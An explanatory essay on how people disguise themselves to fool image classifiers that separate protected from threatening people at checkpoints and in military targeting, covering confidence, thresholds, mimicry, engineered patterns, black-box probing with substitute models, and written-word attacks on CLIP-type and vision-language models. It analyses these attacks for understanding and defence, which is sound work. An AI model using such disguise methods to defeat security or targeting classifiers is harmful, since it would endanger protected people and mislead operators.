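# Disguise and Confident Error in Image Classifiers That Separate Protected from Threatening People

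## What the classifier does and how people disguise themselves from it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers sort harmless things, such as holiday photographs or parts on an assembly line, but some sort people by the danger they pose. These separate protected persons, whom the system must not treat as a threat (civilians, medics, authorised visitors), from threatening persons, whom its operators want it to pick out (fighters, armed intruders, people on a watch list). Threatening persons have a reason to look like protected ones, and soldiers and thieves disguised themselves this way long before there were cameras. The classifier also gives a probability with each label, and people or machines act on that probability. A good disguise can therefore produce a wrong label with a high probability, so nobody may check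 the image again.

Some of these systems are in daily use. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches video from existing security cameras for guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, more than 600 schools have it. The software labels objects rather than people, though a person is usually a threat because they are holding a gun. In Iraq and Syria, the US military used Project Maven, its programme for computer analysis of images and video, to recognise enemy personnel and vehicles. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes Maven's part in the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on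 their way home, but the military rejected his claim. Other uses are still in development. The company Enabled Intelligence is to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

### One image, step by step

Suppose a camera at a checkpoint labels everyone who walks up as either protected or threatening. A detector searches the frame for human figures and draws a box around each. The software cuts out each box, rescales it to a fixed size and passes it to a neural network. The network's early layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures. Later layers combine these into features that respond to larger things, such as a strap, a helmet or a long dark object across the chest. The last layer combines those features into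 one raw score per label, called a logit. A logit can take any value, and it means little until it is compared with the other label's logit.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *t* is the logit for "threatening" and *p* the logit for "protected", then

probability of threatening = e^t / (e^t + e^p)

and the probability of protected is whatever remains up to 100%. With only two labels this is the same as applying the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−d), to the difference *d* = *t* − *p*. The classifier gives the label with the higher probability, and that probability is its confidence.

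If a man walks up with a rifle across his chest, the network might compute logits of 3.0 for threatening and 0.5 for protected. Since e^3.0 is about 20.1 and e^0.5 is about 1.6, the probability of threatening is 20.1 / 21.7, or 92%. A guard stops anyone whose probability of being threatening is at or above the operators' threshold of 20%, so the guard stops him. The next day the man comes back with the rifle under a medic's coat, and the logits are 0.5 for threatening and 3.5 for protected. The probability of threatening falls to 5%, so the network labels him "protected" with 95% confidence and the barrier opens. This is a confident mistake, a wrong label whose confidence is high enough for the system to act on it.

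Softmax uses only the difference between the two logits, and the two probabilities it produces always add up to 100%, so none is left for "cannot tell". If the coat hides the evidence of a rifle, the probability of "threatening" falls and the probability of "protected" rises by the same amount.

*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016) describes a working experimental robot that follows the same sequence. The system detected people in video from a camera on a remote-controlled ground vehicle, cropped each person to 227 by 227 pixels and classified the crop with a 22-layer network. The network had already learned a thousand everyday categories from 1.2 million images, and the researchers retrained it on pictures with and without firearms. The operator, wearing a headset, saw a green box around a civilian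 and a red one around a "probable terrorist", each with a percentage, and made the final decision. The 40% error rate on noisy video is only of historical interest, but the choice of cue is still relevant. The system classified people as threatening based on whether they had a visible gun. In the published example, an unarmed man gets a threat probability of 0, and a man with a pistol inside his jacket would presumably get a probability very close to that.

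### Two errors and one threshold

The checkpoint can miss a threat by labeling a threatening person as protected, or raise a false alarm by labeling a protected person as threatening. The guard acts on the threshold, so the threshold determines how many errors of each kind occur in practice. The numbers below are invented and describe a week in which 1,000 people pass through, ten of them threatening.

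| Guard stops anyone at or above | Missed threats (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 60 |
| 4% | 1 | 300 |

With the threshold at 4%, the guard stops the man in the medic's coat, but also 300 people who have done nothing. Only 9 of the 309 people stopped, about 3%, are threatening. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operators need a better classifier or other evidence.

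Real figures can be as lopsided. Matthews reports that Maryland's inspector general for education examined the use of Omnilert in Baltimore County schools and found that the company's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to the police. Some of the others involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were software errors. Both false alarms and alleged misses have led to lawsuits. Four students in Maryland sued over an alert in which, they say, the software gave a 90% probability that a teenager who had been eating crisps had a gun. In Nashville, a student injured in a fatal school shooting in January 2025 alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. In the complaint, which remains unproven, the student also alleges that the company did not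 adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon.

Whether to act on a figure like 95% depends on the classifier's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated classifier gives answers at 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Neural networks are often not well calibrated. Even perfect calibration only describes accuracy across a large group of answers, and doesn't show which people in the group are mislabelled. Among 1,000 people labelled protected at 95% confidence, a calibrated classifier makes 50 mistakes, and all 50 could be armed men in medics' coats.

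Calibration also holds only for the kind of images on which it was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, such as a new season, a different camera or another country's uniforms. The journalist Kelsey Atherton gives a military example in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. American Patriot missile batteries went to Iraq in 2003 prepared for heavy missile attack. In the first 30 days they faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties overhead, about 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one. One battery identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The case is an analogy, because the Patriot used radar rather than photographs and broken communications also played a part, but it shows how a system can encounter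 a very different mix of objects from the one its users planned for. At a checkpoint, an adversary can also cause the shift on purpose by wearing clothes that only protected people wore in the training images.

### Three kinds of disguise

Mimicry is disguise by real clothing, emblems, objects or behaviour, and it would mislead a human observer too. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) lists ways a fighter may pass as a civilian to an enemy soldier: not wearing a uniform, travelling with a child, or hiding weapons. A soldier who is deceived mistakes a false belief for an accurate one, which is the human counterpart of a classifier's confident error. *The Prevalence of Guile* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) describes an older case. In 1901 the American officer Frederick Funston dressed 85 loyal Filipino soldiers as guerrillas, posed with four other officers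 as their prisoners, and sent forged letters ahead to announce reinforcements. The rebel leader Emilio Aguinaldo sent back instructions for the route. The party arrived at his headquarters as, in effect, authorised visitors, and arrested him.

The designer of an engineered pattern uses optimisation to find the change to an image that most favours the wrong label, within limits on how large or visible the change may be. A human may take the pattern for decoration, or not notice it, and still see the person for what they are. The survey of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes an early physical example, a pair of printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition systems. A worn pattern must keep working across different distances, angles and lighting, which makes it harder to produce than a change to a digital file.

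Impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person, and it matters where the system matches faces against a list. It is an aim more than a technique, so it overlaps with the other two; wearers of the printed frames could use them either to avoid recognition or to pass as somebody else. Cruder methods are common. NIST cites the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others to get unemployment benefits. These people were very different from armed intruders, but the figure is evidence that ordinary people try this in large numbers against a deployed system.

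### Hiding from the camera and passing in front of it

Someone who wants to get past the checkpoint could try to hide from the camera, or could walk up in plain view and pass for a medic. Bell and Whaley, two writers on military deception, argue that all deception consists of hiding the real or showing the false. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls these dissimulation and simulation. Hiding takes three forms: masking (blending into the background), repackaging (giving the real thing a different appearance) and dazzling (confusing an observer who knows that something is there). Showing also takes three forms: mimicking, inventing and decoying.

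Hiding from the camera and passing as a medic affect different stages of the checkpoint system. Hiding defeats the detector. If the detector draws no box around a person, there is no crop to classify and no score, but a guard who can see that person on the screen without a box has a reason to be suspicious. One of the two detectors that Sawarkar and colleagues tried stopped detecting people as soon as something covered part of the body. When someone passes as a medic, the detector still works, and the guard is reassured by seeing a box and a score.

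Hiding and showing overlap more than the scheme suggests. Bell and Whaley themselves hold that all showing involves hiding. They class "a few bits of uniform" as repackaging, a form of hiding, but they class an Israeli patrol's use of Bedouin sandals to leave Arab footprints as mimicking, a form of showing. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which still uses the scheme to sort the deceptions of AI agents, defines repackaging as disguising the real as something benign and mimicking as imitating a pattern that the target trusts. A medic's coat over a rifle fits both definitions, and the term mimicry, as used for classifiers, covers both. A two-label classifier increases the overlap. Because its probabilities must add up to 100%, a man who lowers the probability of "threatening" just by hiding his rifle also raises the probability of "protected", and so shows the system something false.

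### What the adversary knows and can try

How worrying a disguise is depends on the threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, knows and can change. At the checkpoint, the adversary wants the classifier to miss a threat, which with only two labels means labelling a threatening person as protected. The adversary can change clothes, objects and behaviour, but has no access to the image file once the camera has taken the picture.

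Adversaries' knowledge of the classifier varies much more. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the adversary has full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the adversary has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly because they are the worst case. Black-box attacks on image classifiers are also practical, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, and they work even when the system returns only a label. At a physical checkpoint, testing a disguise in advance would be slow and conspicuous because somebody would have to walk to the barrier for each query. An adversary can avoid much of this by training a substitute model and testing disguises on it, since patterns that fool one network often fool another.

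Mimicry demands far less than the engineered patterns described above, because anyone who watches a checkpoint for an afternoon may learn that medics are let through. The copy can also be incomplete. Bell and Whaley observe that an efficient deceiver copies only as many characteristics as the deception needs. Their example is a hat on a stick, which can draw fire as though a soldier were under it.

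Some evidence suggests that real adversaries prefer simple methods over optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector that judged by appearance whether web pages were phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 in which attackers had altered images to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation. The study concerns web pages rather than people, and its sample included only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it excluded any page that had fooled the detector into a confident error.

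## The visual cues that stand for protected status

Protected status is a legal and social fact that a photograph does not record. A civilian, for example, is someone who does not belong to an armed force and is not taking part in the fighting, and an authorised visitor is someone whose name a host has entered in a register. A camera captures only visible features that tend to go with these statuses, such as a white coat, a red cross, raised hands, a child walking alongside or the absence of a weapon. These features are proxies for protected status, and mimicry works because a person can display them without having that status.

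The people who label the training pictures also judge by the coat or the rifle unless they know who is in the picture. The network then learns their mistakes as correct answers.

*DisplaceNet* (2019) describes a classifier for one such status. It sorts photographs by whether they show displaced people, meaning people forced from their homes by war, persecution or something similar. Its developers argued that recognising objects or scenes would not be enough, so they added an estimate of each person's "dominance level", roughly how much the person seems in control of the situation. This estimate still relies on appearance. The comparison pictures showed no human rights violation, so the task never required distinguishing a displaced person from a fighter in the same camp.

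Military research on image recognition often does not distinguish protected people from threatening ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) reports tests of ready-made models on new military images, but with only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". The researchers put tanks and buses in one class to evaluate models trained on civilian data. A model could get a perfect score on this test without being able to tell a soldier from a farmer. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from object recognition, and applying it to people is an extrapolation.

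### A visible gun as the sign of a threat

The robot-vision system that Sawarkar and colleagues built in 2016 labeled a person a "probable terrorist" based only on a visible gun. They mention facial emotions and walking patterns as other possible signs of a terrorist, but did not use them.

| | Visible gun | No visible gun |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatening person** | Correct: an attacker holding a rifle | Missed threat: an attacker with a hidden pistol or explosives |
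| **Protected person** | False alarm: a police officer, an armed medic | Correct: an unarmed passer-by |

The Geneva Conventions let medics carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a medic may be armed. A surrendering fighter may also still be holding a rifle for the first few seconds. Sawarkar and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that their system does not distinguish an armed serviceman from an unknown armed person, and they leave that to future work.

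These errors would remain even if the network recognised every visible gun. Suppose 1,000 people reach the checkpoint and ten are threatening, of whom four hide their weapons. Among the 990 protected people, 20 are police officers or guards who carry guns openly. A flawless gun detector stops 26 people, of whom six are threatening, and lets the other four threatening people through. A sharper camera or a larger network would not improve these figures, because the network already makes no mistakes at the task it was trained for. The operators would need a different proxy, or information from somewhere other than the image.

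### Shortcuts, and changes the network ignores

The designers of a gun detector know which proxy for threat they have chosen. When a network trains directly on pictures labelled "protected" and "threatening", nobody chooses the proxy, because training strengthens whatever features separate the two sets. If the photographers took their pictures of medics outside white tents and of fighters on hillsides, the tents separate the sets as well as the medics' coats do.

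Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule of this kind a shortcut. It works on test images from the same source as the training images and fails when conditions change. They trained a small network on pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly sorted new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were in the other corners, it confused stars with moons, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. An ordinary accuracy test does not expose this, since the test pictures usually have the same regularity as the training pictures.

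A network that depends on a shortcut may also ignore features that matter. Researchers call a classifier excessively invariant when its output stays the same even though the true class of the image has changed. A later section covers computed patterns, which change the output without changing the true class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied handwritten digits and everyday photographs and found that they could replace the class-defining content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations.

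They attribute this partly to the usual training objective. For each training image, the objective adds a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose every protected person in the training images wears a medic's coat and no threatening person does. Once the network gives people in coats a 99% probability of being protected, the penalty for each of them is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. Learning anything else about these people would barely reduce the penalty.

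In the checkpoint example, the coat hid the rifle. An excessively invariant classifier might label a man "protected" even if he carried the rifle openly over the coat. If every fighter in the training images holds a rifle, the network may have learned that cue too, and he might not get that label. But then no training image shows a coat and a rifle together, so the training doesn't establish which cue should determine the label.

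Training a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly helps against computed patterns, but it can make the problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to handwritten digits so that human labellers read them as different digits. Networks with a mathematical guarantee against changes of that size kept their original answers, which were now wrong. The study did not test images of people, but the principle is relevant to small weapons. In a crop of 227 by 227 pixels, the size Sawarkar and colleagues used, a pistol might cover a few hundred of the 51,529 pixels.

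### Measuring how much a model depends on the scene

Developers can measure this kind of dependence before they deploy a model. Mohammad and Younis (2026) did so in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* for open vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They digitally erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked the model whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The difference between the two error rates measures the model's reliance on the scene.

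Models that showed high reliance when tested on edited pictures also tended to report absent objects in unedited ones. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.78, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. For one test, the researchers took new photographs from two big collections and made 80% of the questions misleading, mostly by asking about absent objects that the scene suggested. The model with the lowest error on ordinary questions got 30.4% wrong. When the researchers took measured reliance into account in choosing a model, the error was 18.8%.

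Not every background has this effect. On photographs from a third collection, nearly all the models answered most of the misleading questions correctly. In another experiment, swapping the backgrounds behind birds hardly changed the accuracy of ten models. All these questions concern objects and animals. The equivalent error at a checkpoint would be reporting a rifle on an unarmed medic standing among sandbags and army trucks. These experiments did not test whether current models make that error.

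### Red crosses and raised hands

Emblems are designed to stand for protected status. The red cross exists so that a stranger can recognise a medical unit from a distance, and its bold, standard shape makes it easy for a detector to find. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) shows a standard object detector finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The detector draws separate boxes around a tent and a cross. A system can then use a simple rule to infer that the cross is on the tent if the cross's box lies inside the tent's.

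Published frames from the same work's trials on surrender show the system identifying a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands at some distance from a rifle. These examples show that recognition is possible but not how often it fails. The researchers also suggest treating surrender as a sequence, in which a person holds a gun, discards it and raises their hands. A sequence gives the system more information than a single frame, although it would not reveal a second weapon.

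A camera has to be able to see the emblem. Darkness and dust can hide it, and an infrared sensor, which registers heat, may not distinguish a coloured cross from the canvas around it. People miss emblems too. Devitt and colleagues cite attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan in 2015 and in Yemen, where the hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent. The attackers mistook them for military targets.

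For that reason, Devitt and colleagues propose using recognition only to call off attacks. If the software misses an emblem, the people under it are no worse off than they would be without the software. If it accepts an emblem on a vehicle full of fighters, it misses a threat. Devitt and colleagues expect such errors to be infrequent when they arise naturally, and suggest new legal restrictions for people who cause them on purpose. If the fighters' vehicle displays a red cross, the detector makes no visual error by recognizing it. Checking whether the vehicle has a right to the emblem requires something beyond an image, such as a way to authenticate the emblem.

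Most protected people wear no emblem. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, point out that a weapon system would have to infer their status from signs that they are surrendering, wounded or unarmed. They suggest training a classifier on drone footage and analysing posture, but they report no test results. Posture is also an ambiguous cue. From above, a wounded soldier lying still, who is protected, can look much like a soldier lying in ambush, who is not.

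Hinck and colleagues therefore propose that the system instead recognise people who are fighting and treat everyone else as protected. Civilians would no longer have to match anyone's idea of a civilian to be protected. But mimicry would also be easier, because a fighter could pass as protected without a medic's coat or a white flag, just by not looking like a fighter.

### Why a written word can outweigh the object

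Some people display their status in writing, with "PRESS" on a vest or "VISITOR" on a badge. Words in an image have an unusually strong effect on models descended from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images brings each image's embedding close to its caption's. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a medic" and "a photo of a soldier", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. A user could build a classifier of protected and threatening people this way in a few minutes, without collecting any training pictures.

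Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that words in a picture could override its content. When they overlaid the word "iPod" on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reported that a handwritten note was enough to make CLIP label an apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

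The captions are largely the cause. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and the captions often repeated it. For example, the caption of a book cover tends to be the book's title. A network can match that image to its caption by reading the title, without learning anything about the rest of the cover.

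To test how much the text mattered, Lin and colleagues removed it from the images and measured how well CLIP matched them to their captions. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they removed similar patches at random, it fell only to 0.326. LAION-2B's creators had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard any image-caption pair that scored below 0.28, so they probably passed its bias toward text on to later models.

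*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites work that traced the effect to particular components in the later layers of CLIP's image network. These components copy information about written text into the summary that CLIP compares with the captions.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of real photographs for measuring the effect. The set has 1,162 pictures of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, plus a copy of each picture with the note blanked out. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The written word reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table gives results for some individual models, including some that combine an image network with a large language model.

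| Model | Accuracy with a blank note | Accuracy with a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, one of the larger versions | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with an 8-billion-parameter language model | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA with a 34-billion-parameter language model | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP did worse with the note than it would have by guessing, which is right half the time when there are two options. The other rows suggest that a stronger language model compensates for a weak image network, though Westerhoff and colleagues found exceptions.

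Newer models have not eliminated the problem. When Mohammad and Younis put yes-or-no questions about the same photographs to 30 open models, the best still got 11.5% wrong. A model's accuracy on ordinary questions about visible objects did not predict its accuracy on this test (rank correlation −0.01). Resistance to one kind of text also did not imply resistance to another, since models that were easily misled by a caption denying that an object was there were, if anything, less affected by notes naming a different object. Developers who want to know whether their model would follow the word "PRESS" would therefore have to test it with labels that people actually wear.

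Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, pasted words and logos onto photographs and had models judge people's age, gender and whether they were smiling, as well as aircraft types and countries. They counted an attack as successful only if the model still gave the right answer when a blank patch covered the same spot, which rules out errors caused merely by hiding something important. Success rates reached 90%, and the models' confidence in the wrong answer rose. Words had the strongest effect and logos without words the weakest. An addition did not have to name the wrong class, only to be associated with it. Medical symbols, for example, pushed judgements of age towards "senior".

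These results suggest that a model of this type could label an armed man "journalist" because his vest says "PRESS", even with his rifle in plain view. This would be another case of excessive invariance, with the word in place of the coat. None of these studies tested armed people or press vests, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect in practice. Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture, so lettering on a distant figure should matter less. Qraitem and colleagues added their changes digitally, so folds and shadows could not distort them as they might on a real vest.

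Making the model ignore all writing would be a poor solution. The word "iPod" is irrelevant to identifying a meerkat, but most people who wear "PRESS" on a vest probably are journalists, and a classifier that ignored the word would raise more false alarms against them. Developers would want the model to count the word as evidence without letting it cancel the evidence of the rifle. Qraitem and colleagues tried something close to this by describing the added words and logos in the prompt so that the model could take them into account. This reduced the attacks' success rate by at most 15%.

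## Why a good disguise defeats an accurate classifier

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on people who are not trying to fool it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much of that accuracy remains when some people do try.

### Sixty fighters in medics' coats

Suppose 900 civilians and 100 fighters pass a checkpoint in a month, and none of the fighters is in disguise. The classifier labels 98% of the civilians "protected" and wrongly gives the same label to 5% of the fighters. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with this label really is a civilian is

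(0.98 × 0.9) / (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.882 / 0.887 = 99.4%

Of the 887 people the classifier labels as protected, 882 are civilians. For simplicity, assume that it gives each of these labels a confidence of 99.4%, so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

The next month, 60 of the 100 fighters come in medics' coats, and the classifier labels them "protected" as often as it does civilians. On average, 58.8 of the disguised fighters and 2 of the 40 undisguised fighters get through.

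| | No disguises | 60 fighters disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians labelled protected | 882 | 882 |
| Fighters labelled protected | 5 | 60.8 |
| Protected labels that are right | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| Fighters missed | 5% | 61% |
| Confidence in a protected label | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The network computes its confidence from the image alone, and a picture of a medic's coat does not show how many fighters have started wearing one, so the confidence stays the same as the disguise becomes more common.

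Among the protected labels, confidence now exceeds accuracy by about 6 percentage points. This average gap is small because civilians with a protected label outnumber disguised fighters with one by 15 to 1, but the classifier confidently mislabels 58.8 of the 60 disguised fighters. An inspector who saw only the average might conclude that the system needed a small adjustment.

The average also combines people in medics' coats with everyone else. If 90 of the 900 civilians are medics, 150 people in medics' coats now arrive at the checkpoint, and only 60% of them are medics. For this group, the classifier's confidence is 39 percentage points too high.

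### More fighters, or fighters who look different

Bayes' rule can also be written in odds:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

Before the classifier labels a person, the odds that they are a civilian are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the classifier gives the protected label to civilians than to fighters. Without disguises it is 98% / 5%, or 19.6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 176 to 1 after the label, equivalent to the 99.4% given earlier. With 60 fighters in coats, the ratio drops to 98% / 60.8%, or 1.6, and the odds after the label drop to 14.5 to 1. If all 100 fighters disguised themselves equally well, the ratio would be 1, and a protected label would be right 90% of the time, the same as guessing that everyone at the checkpoint is a civilian.

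A change in the share of fighters affects only the first term, while a change in their appearance affects only the second. Both are distribution shifts, and they can reduce the protected label's accuracy by the same amount. If 575 of every 1,000 people were fighters and none were disguised, the label's accuracy would fall to about 93.6%. But the classifier would still miss only 5% of fighters, and operators who knew the new share could correct the confidence by changing the first term.

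No such correction helps the guard detect a fighter disguised in a coat. The operators could lower the confidence of every protected label to 93.6%, which would make it correct on average. Or they could lower it to 60% for people in coats and leave it above 99% for everyone else labeled protected. Either way, a real medic and a disguised fighter get the same confidence, so the guard still cannot tell which of them to stop.

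A spot check of people labelled "protected" would find about 6% fighters after either change, but the number of alerts would differ. In the first month the classifier labels 113 people "threatening". That number would rise to about 555 with 575 undisguised fighters, but it falls to 57 when the 60 fighters put on coats. A drop in alerts can therefore mean that the checkpoint has become less safe.

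### The limit set by identical appearance

A better network would not necessarily help. The likelihood ratio for an image is the probability that a real medic produces it divided by the probability that a disguised fighter does. If these probabilities are equal for every image, the ratio is always 1, and the odds stay at 90 medics to 60 fighters whatever the image shows. Any rule for sorting the images must then treat the two groups alike, so a rule that stops 80% of the disguised fighters also stops 80% of the medics. A sharper camera could help only by recording a difference between the groups that the old camera missed.

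Fighters in medics' coats still differ from civilians as a group, because only one civilian in ten is a medic. To remove that difference too, the fighters would have to copy the civilian mix, with most dressed as ordinary travellers.

Some cues have a ratio near 1 even without deceit. Devitt gives the example of a Médecins Sans Frontières patient. The organisation treats fighters as well as civilians, so its help is poor evidence that someone is a civilian. Devitt also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition for knowledge, under which an observer knows that a person is a civilian only if the observer would not believe it if it were false. A classifier that relies on coats fails this condition even when it correctly labels a real medic, because it would have given a disguised fighter the same label.

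When the groups are similar but not identical, the limit depends on their total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all possible sets of images, between the two groups' chances of producing an image in the set. It is 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups that never produce the same image. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use a standard result called Le Cam's lemma:

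false-alarm rate + missed-threat rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The lemma holds for any two distributions, although the paper applies it to text. No detector can beat this minimum, but a test that compares how probable each image is in the two groups can reach it. If the distance between medics and disguised fighters is 0.05, a classifier that misses only 20% of the disguised fighters must wrongly flag at least 75% of the medics.

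### Strategic classification

So far the fighters' disguises have taken no effort or money. Strategic classification is the study of classification when people can spend effort or money changing their features to get a better label, and the classifier's designer anticipates this. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that could select pupils by the number of books in their homes. The number predicts success well until parents learn about the rule and fill an attic with unread books.

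The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant, who has features *x*, may change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and will make the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants the final label to match Contestant's true label before any change.

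For a broad class of cost functions, Jury's best answer is to raise the threshold. Suppose people are scored from 0 to 10 on how protected they look. Every civilian scores at least 6 and every fighter at most 5. Each extra point costs 1 to fake, and being labelled a civilian is worth 2. If the threshold is 6, any fighter who scores above 4 will use a disguise and be labelled a civilian. If it is 7.5, even a fighter who scores 5 would have to spend 2.5 to gain 2, so no fighter will use one. Civilians who score between 6 and 7.5 must spend up to 1.5 on looking more like civilians, which is still worth it to them. Everyone then gets the right label. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) has a similar result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The designer can keep the weights that were best without gaming and move only the threshold.

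The example works only if passing is worth the same to everybody and every point is expensive. If passing is worth 5 to a fighter planning an attack and 2 to a farmer on the way to market, the threshold has to be 10 to keep out a fighter who scores 5, and civilians who score 8 or less will go home. If a fighter can raise his score from 2 to 9 by buying a medic's coat, he can pass any threshold that medics themselves can meet.

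Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer loses revenue by removing a link from a message. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of what spammers lose by changing their messages was partly wrong. But those losses are much easier to estimate than what an armed group would lose by disguising itself.

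Keeping the classifier secret offers only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* adds that people commonly know part of a classifier and act on what they know. At a checkpoint, knowing how the classifier treats coats might be enough to choose a disguise that fools it.

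Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to classifiers that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026), Filmus, Moran and colleagues constructed a family of rules that is very easy to learn from examples until people can shift their features by a fixed amount, after which no number of examples is enough. They also proved that this cannot happen when ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms suffice to describe both the rules and the possible changes, as they do for common neural networks. But learnability only means that enough data leads to nearly the best rule available,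 and that rule is still poor if fighters can look exactly like medics.

Some changes of appearance are not deceptive. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) separates research in which people's true labels stay the same from research in which their actions can change them. A fighter who hides a rifle is still a fighter, but one who puts it down and surrenders becomes a protected person. When a real medic puts on a cleaner coat to get through, the resulting label is correct. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) states more generally that manipulation harms the designer only when the person should have been rejected.

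Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, brought the idea to image classifiers. The usual defence prepares a network for an opponent who benefits from any wrong label. At a checkpoint, hardly anybody wants the label "threatening", so preparing for such an opponent wastes effort. In one experiment, the opponent gained only by getting an animal labelled as a vehicle or the reverse. A network trained against that aim was right on 73.4% of attacked pictures and 85.1% of unaltered ones, compared with 67.4% and 79.8% for a network trained against every error. The attacks were small changes to pixels, so the experiment supports modelling what an opponent wants but does not show that the method would work against clothing.

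### Who pays for suspicion

If the guard stops everyone wearing a medic's coat, he catches all 60 disguised fighters but also stops all 90 medics. The fighters can then switch to farmers' clothes, and the guard will suspect farmers instead.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the "social burden" of a classifier as the least effort that people who deserve acceptance must make to get it, averaged over those people. In the example with scores, a threshold of 6 puts no burden on civilians, while a threshold of 7.5 puts a burden of 1.5 on a civilian who scores 6. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions about this effort, that the social burden rises whenever an institution becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming.

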